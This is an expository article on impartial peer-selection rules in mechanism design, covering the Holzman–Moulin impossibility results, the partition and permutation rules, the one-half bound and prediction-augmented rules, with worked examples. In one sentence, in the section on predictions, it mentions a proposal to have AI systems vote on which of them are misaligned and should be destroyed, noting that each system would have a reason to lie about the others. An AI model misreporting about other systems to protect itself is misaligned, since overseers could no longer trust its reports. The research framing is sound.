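# Choosing a winner by peer review: selection rules that resist self-interest, and how networks among reviewers change them

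## What goes wrong when candidates judge one another?

In peer selection, the members of a group choose one or more winners from among themselves. A learned society does this when its members vote to give one of their own a prize, and a funding agency does it when it asks the applicants in a round to review one another's proposals. Peer selection is attractive because the people best able to judge a piece of work are often those who do similar work. But each judge is also a candidate and so has a reason to rank competitors low. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), on how peer review can cope with a flood of submissions, acknowledges this problem but leaves it outside its model. The theory of peer selection is part of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies rules that give good results even when the people who use them are self-interested.

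Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev apply for a single grant. Each gives the other three applicants a score out of ten, and the applicant with the highest average wins.

| Applicant | From Ana | From Ben | From Chloe | From Dev | Average, honest scores | Average after Ana's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Ben | 9, then 7 | – | 8 | 8 | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 | – | 5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
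| Dev | 5 | 6 | 4 | – | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If everyone scores honestly, Ben wins with an average of 8.33 and Ana comes second with 8.00. Suppose Ana instead gives Ben a 7, though she thinks he deserves a 9. Ben's average falls to 7.67, Ana's stays at 8.00, and Ana wins the grant. Nobody reading the score sheet would find the 7 odd.

Ana never changed her own average, so a ban on scoring oneself does not help here. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, make the same point about ordinary plurality voting, in which each person nominates one other and the person with the most nominations wins. My vote doesn't change my own total, but it changes other people's totals and so my standing relative to them. No tie-breaking rule fixes this. Suppose everyone receives exactly one nomination and the tie-break favours Jill. If she switches her vote to someone else, that person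 has two nominations and Jill loses, so whether she wins depends on her own vote. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, give an even smaller example with three people, two of whom tie with two nominations each. A coin toss would decide between them, but either can win outright by withholding his nomination of the other.

### The standard model

In the standard model, each of n people, called agents, is both a candidate and a judge of the other candidates. Each agent sends a report about the others to an organiser, and a rule determines the winner from these reports. A report may be a score, a ranking or a list of nominations. Theorists mostly use nominations. Olckers and Walsh count 37 papers on the kind of rule defined below, and 21 of them use nominations.

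The nomination graph, G, has an arrow from each agent to every agent she nominates, and no arrow from an agent to herself. *Sum of Us*, by Alon, Fischer and colleagues, lets each agent nominate as many others as she likes, including none, whereas Holzman and Moulin require exactly one nomination. Agent i's in-degree, δ(i), is the number of nominations she receives, which the model uses as the measure of merit. Δ is the largest in-degree in the graph.

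This is a crude measure of merit, since a missing arrow can mean either that a judge thinks poorly of a candidate or that she has never heard of him. Alon and colleagues raise this problem when they consider replacing arrows with scores, and conclude that adding up scores makes little sense in general. They make an exception for conferences, where every paper usually gets the same number of reviews, so the highest total is also the highest average. The grant example above fits the model for the same reason.

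The rule may choose the winner by lottery, giving each agent i a probability fᵢ(G) of winning. These probabilities add up to at most 1, because some rules occasionally select no winner. A rule is deterministic if every probability it assigns is 0 or 1.

### What one can ask of a rule

An impartial rule is one under which nothing an agent reports can change that agent's own chance of selection. In the notation of Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, slightly simplified:

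fᵢ(G) = fᵢ(G′) whenever G and G′ differ only in the arrows that leave i.

The highest-average rule fails this test, because Ana's report on Ben moved her own chance from 0 to 1.

A rule is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if telling the truth is at least as good for each agent as any lie, whatever the others report. Let mᵢ be agent i's truthful report, m′ᵢ any other report she might send, and m₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else, and read ≿ᵢ as "i likes at least as well as":

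f(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) ≿ᵢ f(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ) for every agent i and all m′ᵢ and m₋ᵢ.

Many authors, Alon and colleagues among them, call this property strategyproofness.

Neither property is hard to get if one asks for nothing else. An organiser who ignores every report and draws lots has a rule that is both impartial and DSIC, and useless for finding merit. So the theory needs a standard of quality as well, and it has two. The first comes from Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, who suppose that each agent either is or is not deserving. An efficient rule always selects a deserving agent when there is one and all report truthfully. With D for the set of deserving agents and m for the truthful reports:

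if D is not empty, the probabilities fᵢ(m) of the agents i in D add up to 1.

The other standard uses nominations. A rule is α-optimal, for a number α between 0 and 1, if the winner's expected number of nominations is always at least the fraction α of the largest number any agent received:

∑ᵢ fᵢ(G) · δ(i) ≥ α · Δ for every nomination graph G.

Suppose Ben has three nominations, Ana and Chloe have one each and Dev has none. A winner drawn by lot from the four has 5/4 nominations on average, about 42 per cent of Ben's three. But α must hold for every graph, and in a graph with only one arrow, the draw picks the nominated person one time in four. Drawing lots among four people is therefore only 1/4-optimal. Because α is a worst-case guarantee, it can badly understate how well a rule does in typical cases.

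The two standards are connected in one special case, where everyone knows who deserves to win and nominates exactly those people. Each deserving agent then receives a nomination from every other agent, and the rest receive none, so an α-optimal rule selects a deserving agent with probability at least α. A 1-optimal rule would be efficient in this case, but no impartial rule is 1-optimal.

### When agents care who else wins

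If each agent cares most about being selected herself, every DSIC rule is impartial. Suppose two of Ana's possible reports gave her different chances of winning. She would send the one with the higher chance whatever she believed, so she would lie whenever the other report was the true one.

The converse requires an assumption about agents' preferences. Fischer and Klimm point out in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that impartiality and strategyproofness are equivalent if an agent's utility depends only on her own chances of winning. Holzman and Moulin build this assumption into their model, where an agent has a selfish interest in whether she wins and only a disinterested opinion about who should win if she does not.

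Bloch and colleagues drop the assumption. Their agents care first about their own probability of winning. Between lotteries that give her the same chance, an agent prefers the one that gives more probability to her friends and less to her enemies, whether or not they deserve to win. Impartiality is then too weak to ensure honest reports. Suppose the organiser removes Ana from the list of candidates and makes her the sole judge of the other three. The rule is impartial, because Ana cannot win whatever she says and the organiser ignores everyone else's reports. But if Chloe is Ana's friend and Ben her enemy, Ana will name Chloe even when only Ben deserves the grant. To be DSIC, a rule must also prevent agents from shifting probability towards their friends or away from their enemies by lying.

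The damage comes from wanting someone to win for reasons unconnected with merit, not simply from caring about the outcome for others. Under the impartial rule that Alon and colleagues propose, agents who get some extra satisfaction whenever a person they honestly approve of wins still have no reason to lie, because a nomination can only help the person nominated.

### Four networks

How well a rule works depends on the relationships among the agents, which four different networks describe. These networks are easy to confuse in a small field because the same people appear in all of them. Suppose the four applicants are researchers in one such field and the nominations have just been counted.

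| Pair | Nominations | Can judge each other's work | Relationship | Joint paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | each nominates the other | yes | enemies | yes |
| Ana and Chloe | Ana nominates Chloe | yes | friends | no |
| Ana and Dev | none | no | impartials | no |
| Ben and Chloe | Chloe nominates Ben | yes | impartials | no |
| Ben and Dev | Dev nominates Ben | no | friends | no |
| Chloe and Dev | none | yes | impartials | yes |

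The observation network records who can judge whose quality, whereas the nomination graph records what people say. In the model in *Friend-based Ranking* (Bloch and Olckers, 2018), each person can compare only herself and her direct neighbours in this network, so Ana can compare her neighbours Ben and Chloe with each other but not with Dev, who is not her neighbour. Such a network can grow out of daily contact, or the organiser can create it. Bloch and Olckers note that an editor or agency that assigns reviewers to projects is designing an observation network.

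The relationship network marks each pair of agents as friends, enemies or impartials (neither). "Impartial" describes the procedure in the phrase "impartial rule", but two impartials are people with no stake in each other. Dev's vote shows why the organiser might want to know about more than one network. Dev nominates Ben, his friend, whose work he cannot judge. In the nomination graph, Dev's arrow counts as much as Chloe's, although Chloe knows Ben's work and has nothing to gain from his success.

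Last, the authorship graph links reviewers to the papers they wrote, and so to their co-authors. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) treats it as part of a wider graph of conflicts of interest, which also covers shared institutions and ties between advisers and students. In peer grading or a grant round, each reviewer usually has one entry, so the graph consists of separate pairs of one person and one entry. At a conference, a reviewer may have several papers, and a paper may have several authors who all review. Ana and Ben are enemies in the table but share a paper, so Ana has a reason to help their joint paper and hurt his other submissions. For this setting, Xu and colleagues require that no reviewer can change the position of any paper with which she has a conflict.

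Theorists rarely let all four networks vary at once. Bloch and colleagues allow agents to have friends and enemies but assume that every agent knows exactly who is deserving, so the observation network is in effect complete. They also note that agents in earlier work on peer selection care only about their own selection. A guarantee proved with a focus on one network may fail when another doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

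### Where the problem came from

The practical problem is ancient. Cembrano and colleagues mention the Athenian vote to expel a citizen, in which a man who feared expulsion had reason to vote for whoever seemed likely to attract the most votes, whether or not that person deserved exile. The formal idea dates from *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), in which partners must divide a profit. Each partner reports only what the others deserve relative to one another, and her report must not affect her own share.

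With three partners, P, Q and R, exactly one rule meets this condition and also follows the partners' opinions whenever these all fit a single division. It gives P a share of 1/(1 + a + b), where a is the ratio of R's fair share to P's, in Q's opinion, and b is the ratio of Q's fair share to P's, in R's opinion. Suppose all agree that R deserves half the dollar and P and Q a quarter each. Then a = 2 and b = 1, and P gets 25 cents. If P now claims that Q deserves as much as R, Q's share rises from 25 cents to about 33 and R's drops from 50 to 40, while P still gets 25. Nearly two cents of the dollar go to nobody. De Clippel and colleagues proved that no such rule for three partners can avoid this waste, and they found rules for four or more that always pay out the full dollar.

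A prize is harder because it can't be split. In 2011, Alon and colleagues asked how close the winner's nomination count can come to the highest count under an impartial rule. Holzman and Moulin asked in 2013 which reasonable-looking conditions an impartial rule can satisfy together.

Practical uses of peer review motivated much of the later research. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) cite online courses so large that only the students can do the marking, and a pilot at the US National Science Foundation that drew its reviewers from the applicants. The pilot built on an earlier scheme for allocating telescope time, according to the short history of the field in *Impartial Peer Selection* (Lev, Lyon and Mattei, 2024).

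### What the model takes for granted

The model takes the judges' opinions as given and does not cover where they come from or whether they are any good. Olckers and Walsh sort the literature by what the opinions are about. In some models they are matters of taste, in others there is a truth on which all informed judges agree, and in some of these the organiser can also check that truth by spending time or money. A nomination can be mistaken only if there is such a truth. α-optimality does not protect against mistaken nominations, because it compares the winner's number of nominations with the largest number any candidate received, not with merit. If most of the voters are like Dev, a rule can therefore score perfectly on this measure and still pick the wrong person.

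The model also leaves out the effort of forming an opinion, which is most of the work in real reviewing. Impartiality may even weaken the incentive to make that effort. Under an impartial rule, Ana's chance of winning is the same whether she spends a week on the other applications or nominates at random, so if she cares only about winning, she has no reason to read them. Holzman and Moulin observe that every strategy is dominant in such a game, which lets them set incentives aside and study how the rule combines opinions. It also means that an agent gains nothing by reporting honestly rather than at random. An organiser who wants to reward careful judges by improving their own chances, as the National Science Foundation did with its bonus for agreeing with other reviewers, has to give up impartiality. Fischer and Klimm suggest using an impartial rule to pick the winner and a separate reward,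 based on comparing each report with those of other judges, to give judges a strict incentive to evaluate truthfully. They leave open what such a hybrid could achieve.

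## Can a rule ignore each candidate's own vote and still pick the best?

Because an impartial rule cannot let a candidate's nominations affect their own chances, every deterministic impartial rule fails badly in some cases. Lotteries do better, but even the best can guarantee only half of the leader's nominations.

### Why a rule without chance fails

Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. A deterministic rule that uses the votes at all should choose one of them. If it chooses Ana and Ben then withdraws his nomination, he still loses, because his own vote cannot affect whether he wins. But Ben is now the only person with a nomination, so the prize goes to someone with none.

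Alon and colleagues use this argument to show that no deterministic impartial rule is α-optimal for any α above 0. Letting the organiser withhold the prize does not help, because Ben still can't win and nobody else has a nomination.

Allowing more winners does not solve the problem. Alon and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of winners k from 1 to n − 1 among n candidates, every deterministic impartial rule sometimes selects k people who have no nominations even though someone else has one. This is true even when ten people compete for nine places and the rule leaves out only one person. The researchers compare the case of n − 1 winners to the television game *Survivor*, in which a tribe sends one member home. If the members voted for people they trust and could abstain, a deterministic impartial rule would sometimes send home the only member who had received a vote.

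The proof works by counting prizes. Take three people and two prizes. When nobody nominates anyone, the rule leaves somebody out, say Chloe. Now let Ana and Ben each either nominate Chloe or abstain, while Chloe abstains. There are four possible sets of ballots, so the rule awards eight prizes in all. Chloe wins none when everyone abstains, but she must win one in each of the other three sets, where she is the only person nominated. Ana's own vote can't affect whether she wins, so if she wins when she nominates Chloe, she also wins when she abstains and Ben votes as before. Her prizes therefore come in pairs, and so do Ben's. The total is then three plus two even numbers, which is odd and cannot be eight. With n people and k prizes, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of ballots, and the same argument gives an odd total, but the rule awards k · 2ⁿ⁻¹ prizes, which is even.

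The theorem depends on a fixed number of winners and on the freedom to abstain. Alon and colleagues think both conditions are realistic, and say that nearly every application has a fixed number of winners. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) argues instead that real organisers often have some flexibility in that number. This probably depends on the prize. A society can elect only one president, but a funder may be able to find money for one more grant.

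### When everyone must cast exactly one vote

In Holzman and Moulin's model nobody may abstain. Ben cannot withdraw his nomination but only move it to someone else, who then has a nomination too, so the two-person argument no longer works. Holzman and Moulin ask for two modest things besides impartiality:

- **Negative unanimity:** a person whom nobody nominates never wins.
- **Positive unanimity:** a person whom everyone else nominates always wins.

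They proved that no impartial rule satisfies both. The general proof is long, but the proof for four people is short. Suppose an impartial rule did satisfy both conditions. The organiser could shuffle the four names at random before applying the rule, and restore them afterwards. This gives a lottery that treats everyone alike, is still impartial and satisfies both conditions. These properties determine its probabilities for the following four sets of ballots.

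| Ballots | Ana names | Ben names | Chloe names | Dev names | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ana | 1/4 each |
| 2 | Chloe | Chloe | Ana | Ana | Ana 1/2, Chloe 1/2 |
| 3 | Ben | Chloe | Ana | Ana | Ana 1/2, Ben 1/4, Chloe 1/4 |
| 4 | Ben | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana 3/4, Ben 1/4 |

In set 1 the votes form a ring, so all four people are in the same position and each has a 1/4 chance of winning. In set 2 Ben and Dev have no nominations and cannot win, while Ana and Chloe are in mirror-image positions, so each has a 1/2 chance. Set 3 differs from set 1 only in Chloe's vote, so Chloe keeps her 1/4. It differs from set 2 only in Ana's vote, so Ana keeps her 1/2. Dev has no nominations, which leaves 1/4 for Ben. Set 4 differs from set 3 only in Ben's vote, so Ben keeps his 1/4. Chloe and Dev have no nominations, so Ana gets the remaining 3/4. But everyone else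 nominated Ana, so positive unanimity requires her to win for certain.

With n people, the same kind of lottery gives the unanimous favourite a chance of exactly (n − 1)/n. So the theorem also covers lotteries, but the harm there is slight, since in a group of 100 the favourite loses only one time in a hundred. But a deterministic rule that never rewards a person without nominations must sometimes pass over someone with n − 1 nominations for someone with just one, which the favourite herself cast. Even with compulsory votes, then, no deterministic impartial rule guarantees a winner with a fixed fraction of the leader's nominations in groups of every size.

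Lotteries also do worse when people may nominate several others or nobody. A weak requirement is that the winner have at least one nomination whenever everyone else nominates the same person. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022) proves that no impartial lottery can ensure this.

### What the deterministic rules give up

Holzman and Moulin also looked for the least bad deterministic rules in which each person casts one vote. The simplest sets a default winner in advance, say Eli in a group of five, and ignores his vote. It compares the other four in pairs, leaving out any votes the two cast for each other. Whoever beats everyone else wins, and if nobody does, Eli wins. This rule is impartial, but Eli can win without any votes, and gaining a vote can make him lose. Suppose Ana and Chloe vote for Ben, while Ben and Dev vote for Ana. Ana and Ben tie, so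 Eli wins. If Chloe switches her vote from Ben to Eli, Ana beats Ben and wins.

Requiring an outright majority of the counted votes removes this oddity but makes Eli win more often. Alternatively, Eli can choose the default winner. Then nobody wins without a nomination, but Eli can never win, however many people nominate him.

Holzman and Moulin's preferred rules spread influence more evenly by dividing the group into districts. A person becomes a local winner if an absolute majority of her district nominates her. If there are several local winners, everyone else's votes decide between them. If there are none, the prize goes to a default person, whose vote does not count in the first stage. A local winner's majority does not include her own vote, so she cannot create a rival in her district by voting differently, and her vote does not count in the choice between local winners. Each person's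 vote can affect whether any other person wins. Holzman and Moulin argue that the default would rarely be needed if there were many districts, drawn along natural lines such as fields of research, but their theorem shows why they could not remove it altogether.

The district rules also need to know who cast each vote. This is unavoidable, because Holzman and Moulin proved that an impartial rule that uses only the vote totals gives the prize to the same person whatever the votes are. Intuitively, my ballot must not affect my own result, and if the rule treats all ballots alike, my ballot cannot affect anyone else's result either.

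Both of Holzman and Moulin's impossibility results assume that somebody must win. If the organiser may withhold the prize, a simple threshold rule avoids both, as Olckers and Walsh explain. A person with more than half of the nominations wins the prize, and otherwise nobody does. At most one person can pass this threshold, so whether a candidate wins depends only on the nominations they receive, and the rule is impartial. The votes can be anonymous, a unanimous favourite always wins and a person without nominations never does. But a strong field may split the vote and leave the prize unawarded.

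An organiser can also let the number of winners vary. When each person casts at most one vote, *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* describes an impartial rule, plurality with runners-up, that satisfies suitable versions of both unanimity conditions. But some winners may have fewer votes than the leader, because no impartial rule can select only people with the most votes.

### Separating judges from candidates by lot

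Choosing the winner at random eases the two-person problem. If Ana and Ben nominate each other and a coin toss decides, each wins with probability 1/2, and Ben's probability stays the same if he withdraws his vote.

When each person has one vote, the simplest lottery that uses the votes is to draw one person at random and give the prize to her nominee. This is impartial because nobody can nominate herself. But it makes poor use of the votes. Suppose that in a group of 100, the leader has ten nominations and 90 others have one each. The leader then wins only one time in ten, and the winner has 1.9 nominations on average.

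Alon and colleagues instead toss a coin for each person to make her either a judge or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from judges wins. If there are no candidates, the organiser draws a winner from the whole group. The rule is impartial because it ignores candidates' votes, and judges cannot win when there are candidates. It is the simplest example of a partition rule, which divides people into groups and judges each group only by reports from people outside it. Alon and colleagues also use versions with more groups to choose several winners.

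The rule's guarantee of 1/4 follows in three steps. Let the leader have Δ nominations.

1. The leader is a candidate with probability 1/2.
2. When she is, each person who nominated her is a judge with probability 1/2, so on average she has Δ/2 nominations from judges.
3. The winner has at least as many nominations from judges as the leader does, so in these cases the winner also has at least Δ/2 on average.

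The winner's expected number of nominations is therefore at least 1/2 · Δ/2 = Δ/4. This rule cannot guarantee more. If the only nomination in a large group is Dev's for Ben, it counts only when Ben is a candidate and Dev is a judge, which happens a quarter of the time. Ben then wins. Otherwise nobody has a counted vote, and Ben has at most a small chance of winning.

The coin tosses are essential because, if the organiser fixed the two groups in advance, every nomination might be between members of the same group, and the rule would ignore them all.

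### Taking people in a random order

With two groups, many votes go unused because the rule doesn't count the candidates' nominations. Fischer and Klimm use more of the votes by adding k groups one after another, so that more people judge the later candidates. This raises the guarantee to (k − 1)/2k, which is 1/3 for three groups and 9/20 for ten, and approaches 1/2 as the number of groups grows.

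Alon and colleagues had conjectured that some impartial rule reaches 1/2. One rule they tried started with an empty panel of judges, repeatedly added the remaining person with the fewest nominations from the panel, and gave the prize to the last person left. It did well on some difficult cases but failed badly on one they constructed.

Fischer and Klimm's permutation rule reaches 1/2 exactly, by treating every person as a group of one:

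1. Put everyone in a random order. The first person is the provisional winner, with a score of 0.
2. Call up the next person and count her nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out the provisional winner's vote.
3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's score, the newcomer takes over. Her score is the number of nominations she has from everyone earlier in the order, now including the person she has just replaced.
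4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has had a turn. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose Ana and Chloe both nominate Ben, and Ben nominates Ana. Ben leads with two nominations, Ana has one and Chloe has none. The three candidates can be put in six possible orders.

| Order | Second person | Third person | Winner | Winner's nominations | Ben's nominations from people before him |
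|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ben takes over, score 1 | Chloe's count is 0, Ben stays | Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | Chloe takes over, score 0 | Ben's count is 1, he takes over | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | Ana takes over, score 1 | Chloe's count is 0, Ana stays | Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | Chloe takes over, score 0 | Ana's count is 1, she takes over | Ana | 1 | 0 |
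| Chloe, Ana, Ben | Ana takes over, score 0 | Ben's count is 1, he takes over | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | Ben takes over, score 1 | Ana's count is 0, Ben stays | Ben | 2 | 1 |

Ben wins in four of the six orders and Ana in two. The winner has 5/3 nominations on average, which is five sixths of Ben's two.

The last order shows why step 2 leaves out the provisional winner's vote. Ana's only nomination comes from Ben. If it counted, she would tie with him and take his place, so Ben would do better to nominate someone else. Under the actual rule, he gains nothing by nominating Chloe instead of Ana, because he still wins in the same four orders, and Chloe wins in the other two.

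The same reasoning shows that the rule is impartial in general. It doesn't use a candidate's vote before that candidate's turn, and it leaves out the provisional winner's vote when it tests each newcomer. It uses a candidate's vote only after the candidate has failed to take over or has been replaced, and after that the candidate can't win.

The proof of 1/2 uses a fact that Cembrano and colleagues credit to Bousquet, Norin and Vetta. For any fixed order, the winner's final score is at least as high as the number of nominations that anyone has from people earlier in the order. First, the score to beat never falls, because a newcomer takes over only if she at least matches it. Second, if a newcomer fails, her count without the provisional winner's vote was below the score, so adding that one vote can at most make her count equal to the score.

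In a random order, each person who nominated the leader comes before her with probability 1/2, so on average she has Δ/2 nominations from earlier people. The winner always has at least as many, so the winner's average is at least Δ/2. In the example, the last column of the table averages 1, which is half of Ben's two nominations.

The limit in Holzman and Moulin's theorem also applies to the permutation rule when each person has one vote. The winner always has at least one nomination, because the first person in the order must nominate someone who comes later. A unanimous favourite loses only when she comes first, which happens with probability 1/n.

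The same fact gives a rule that uses no randomness, for organisers who can accept either one or two winners. Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm run the procedure on a fixed order and then on its reverse, and select the winner of each run, who may be the same person. Everyone who nominated the leader comes before her in one of the two orders. The selected people therefore have at least as many nominations between them as the leader has, which is at least half the combined total of any two people. Alon and colleagues' theorem would rule this out if the number of winners were fixed.

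Fischer and Klimm note that the permutation rule takes people one at a time, so it cannot process the nominations anonymously. This matters if judges want to keep their opinions private. With a few larger groups, the organiser can process each group's votes together, but the guarantee is below 1/2. Fischer and Klimm leave open whether some other rule could offer both anonymity and a guarantee of 1/2.

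### Why no impartial rule beats one half

The example of Ana and Ben also proves that no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than half the leader's nominations in expectation, so the permutation rule's guarantee is the best possible. Suppose again that they nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. Their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say Ben, has a chance of at most 1/2. If Ben withdraws his nomination, his chance stays the same because the rule is impartial. He is now the only person with a nomination, so the winner's expected number of nominations is at most 1/2, while Ben, the leader, has one.

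The limit is much lower if the rule must also prevent any group from coordinating false reports so that all its members gain. Alon and colleagues proved that such a rule can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1) of the leader's nominations, even if it only has to resist groups of two. Drawing lots among all n people already guarantees 1/n.

### What the worst case leaves out

The limit of 1/2 comes from a case with a single nomination, which is hardly typical of a real competition. Fischer and Klimm worked out how the guarantee of the two-group rule depends on the leader's number of nominations. For even Δ it is

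1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the leader's Δ supporters.

| Leader's nominations | Guaranteed share for the two-group rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 40.6% |
| 10 | 43.8% |
| 100 | 48.0% |

The rule with the 1/4 guarantee therefore guarantees nearly half of the leader's nominations when she has many, and the permutation rule's guarantee of 1/2 also rises with her count. For an organiser who expects dozens of nominations, these two fractions alone are a poor basis for choosing between the rules.

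The guarantee is also an average over the rule's random choices. A particular winner may have fewer than half of the leader's nominations, and the leader's chance of winning may be above or below one half.

Deterministic rules fail more seriously, because even a unanimous favourite can lose, however many votes are cast. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* notes that when people may nominate as many others as they like, these rules also cannot usefully limit how far the winner's vote count falls below the leader's.

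### Adding a prediction from outside

Organisers often have some idea of who is likely to win. In 2025, Cembrano and colleagues studied how much better an impartial rule can do with an outside prediction, such as an expert's, of who will get the most nominations. One motive for their work is the proposal to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed, which would give each system a reason to lie about the others.

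The organiser doesn't know whether the prediction is right, so a rule needs two guarantees. A rule is α-consistent if the winner's expected number of nominations is at least αΔ whenever the prediction is correct. It is β-robust if that number is at least βΔ regardless of the prediction. Always choosing the predicted person is 1-consistent but 0-robust, since she might have no nominations.

Cembrano and colleagues change only the random order in the permutation rule. Everyone draws a random arrival time between 0 and 1, except the predicted person, who arrives at a fixed time ρ between 1/2 and 1. A higher ρ means more confidence in the prediction. The rule remains impartial because the prediction does not depend on anyone's vote.

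If the prediction is correct, each of the leader's nominators arrives before her with probability ρ, so the winner has at least ρΔ nominations on average and the rule is ρ-consistent. If the prediction is wrong, an ordinary supporter arrives before the true leader with probability 1/2. If the predicted person nominated the leader, that vote counts only when the leader arrives after time ρ, which has probability 1 − ρ. Since 1 − ρ is at most 1/2, the winner has at least (1 − ρ)Δ nominations on average, and the rule is (1 − ρ)-robust. With ρ = 3/4, for example, the winner is guaranteed an average of at least three quarters of the leader's nominations if the prediction is right and one quarter if it is wrong.

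No impartial rule offers a better trade-off. Suppose the prediction is Ana, and compare three cases in which nobody else nominates anyone:

- Only Ben votes, and he nominates Ana. The prediction is right, so Ana must win with probability at least α.
- Only Ana votes, and she nominates Ben. The prediction is wrong, so Ben must win with probability at least β.
- Ana and Ben nominate each other. This differs from the first case only in Ana's vote, so Ana's chance is the same as there. It differs from the second only in Ben's vote, so Ben's chance is the same as there.

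In the third case the two chances add up to at most 1, so α + β ≤ 1. The permutation rule with a prediction reaches this limit for every ρ.

Here too the worst case involves a single vote. With ρ = 1, the predicted person always comes last, and the robustness guarantee is 0 only because the leader's one nomination might come from that person. If the leader has ten nominations, the rule loses at most one this way, and on average half of the other nine come from people who arrive before the leader. The winner then has at least 4.5 nominations on average, even if the prediction is wrong.

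A nearly correct prediction also helps. If the predicted person has 90 per cent of the leader's nominations, the winner has at least 0.9ρΔ nominations on average.

An organiser could get the same two guarantees by sometimes giving the prize directly to the predicted person and otherwise using the ordinary permutation rule. For ρ = 3/4, she would give it directly half the time. But if the prediction is Ana and everyone except Ben nominates only Ben, this mixture would still give Ana the prize at least half the time. Cembrano and colleagues' rule can fail to pick Ben only if he comes at the very start of the order, which is unlikely in a large group.

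Predictions help more when everyone casts exactly one vote. Putting the predicted person last in the order is then 1-consistent, meaning that the winner has as many nominations as the leader if the prediction is right, and 1/2-robust, meaning that the winner still has at least half as many on average if it is wrong. This order never counts the predicted person's own vote, but that is only one vote. If the leader has two nominations, the guarantee of one half holds because the first person in the order nominates someone later, so the winner always has at least one. If the leader has a higher even number of nominations, Δ, the guarantee is (3Δ − 2)/4Δ, which is 62.5 per cent for four nominations and 70 per cent for ten.

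*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) shows that the ordinary permutation rule guarantees two thirds when each person casts one vote, which is more than this rule guarantees when its prediction is wrong. But Cembrano and colleagues also proved that the guarantees for a correct prediction (α) and a wrong one (β) can add up to at most 3/2 in this setting. An impartial rule that makes full use of a correct prediction therefore cannot guarantee more than half when the prediction is wrong.

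## Does it help if each person names only a few others, or if one candidate is far ahead?

The limit of one half comes from a case with a single nomination, and real competitions usually have more. An organiser can also restrict the ballots, for example by telling everyone to name exactly one person. Extra nominations and restricted ballots both improve what an impartial rule can guarantee, though by very different amounts.

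### One nomination each

When everyone must cast exactly one vote, if the leader has only one nomination, so does everyone else, and any winner is as good as any other. The first hard case is a leader with two nominations, which limits the permutation rule's guarantee to 2/3. Fischer and Klimm knew of this limit but had proved a guarantee of only 67/108, about 0.62. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* proved that the rule achieves 2/3.

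In the worst case, Ana has two nominations and a great many other people have one each. Some of these rivals almost certainly come after their nominator in the order and so score 1. If Ana also scores only 1, a later rival will match her and replace her, so she wins only if both her nominators come before her, which happens one time in three. On average, the winner therefore has 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1 = 4/3 nominations, two thirds of Ana's two.

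The same reasoning works for a leader with more nominations. Suppose she has many rivals, each with a share t of her total. She wins when more than that share of her nominators come before her, which has probability of about 1 − t, and otherwise the winner has the share t. On average the winner has 1 − t + t² of the leader's nominations. This is lowest at t = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Weak rivals seldom win, and strong ones are nearly as good as the leader, so rivals with half her support do the most damage. For a leader with an even number Δ of nominations, the exact guarantee is

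(3Δ + 2) / (4Δ + 4),

and for an odd number above 1 it is the same as for the even number just below. That gives 66.7 per cent for two nominations, 70 per cent for four and 74.9 per cent for 200.

The proof depends on a second benefit of single votes, which is that a person who nominates the leader cannot also nominate one of her rivals. An order that puts the leader's supporters too late therefore does not also disadvantage her rivals, and when she loses, she tends to lose to someone with a decent number of votes. With unlimited ballots, the same people may support both the leader and her rivals, so one unlucky order can hurt all the strong candidates together.

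No impartial rule in this setting can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than 3/4 as many nominations as the most-nominated person. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other, Chloe nominates Ana and Dev nominates Ben. One of the two leaders, say Ben, wins with probability at most 1/2. If Ben switches his vote from Ana to Chloe, his chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but he is now the only person with two nominations. The winner then has at most 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/2 nominations on average, which is 3/4 of Ben's two.

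By adding longer chains of voters behind Ana and Ben, *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* lowers this limit, for groups of six or more, to

(3n³ − 19n² + 30n − 4) / (4n(n − 2)(n − 4)).

The limit is lowest for seven people, at 76/105 (about 0.724), and rises back towards 3/4 in larger groups. For 100 people it is 0.747.

The permutation rule can be improved slightly. Its performance falls close to the guaranteed 2/3 only when one person has two or three nominations and nobody else has more than one. For groups of six or more, the improved rule uses the permutation rule about 79 per cent of the time and otherwise uses a second rule that does better in those cases. The second rule gives the leader a chance of 1/2, or 3/4 if she would be at least two votes ahead with her own vote removed. It also gives a chance of 1/2 to a runner-up who would be in first place but for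 her own vote for the leader. Any remaining probability goes to a person the organiser has drawn at random beforehand, whose vote does not count. In groups of five or fewer, drawing one voter and giving the prize to her nominee is enough.

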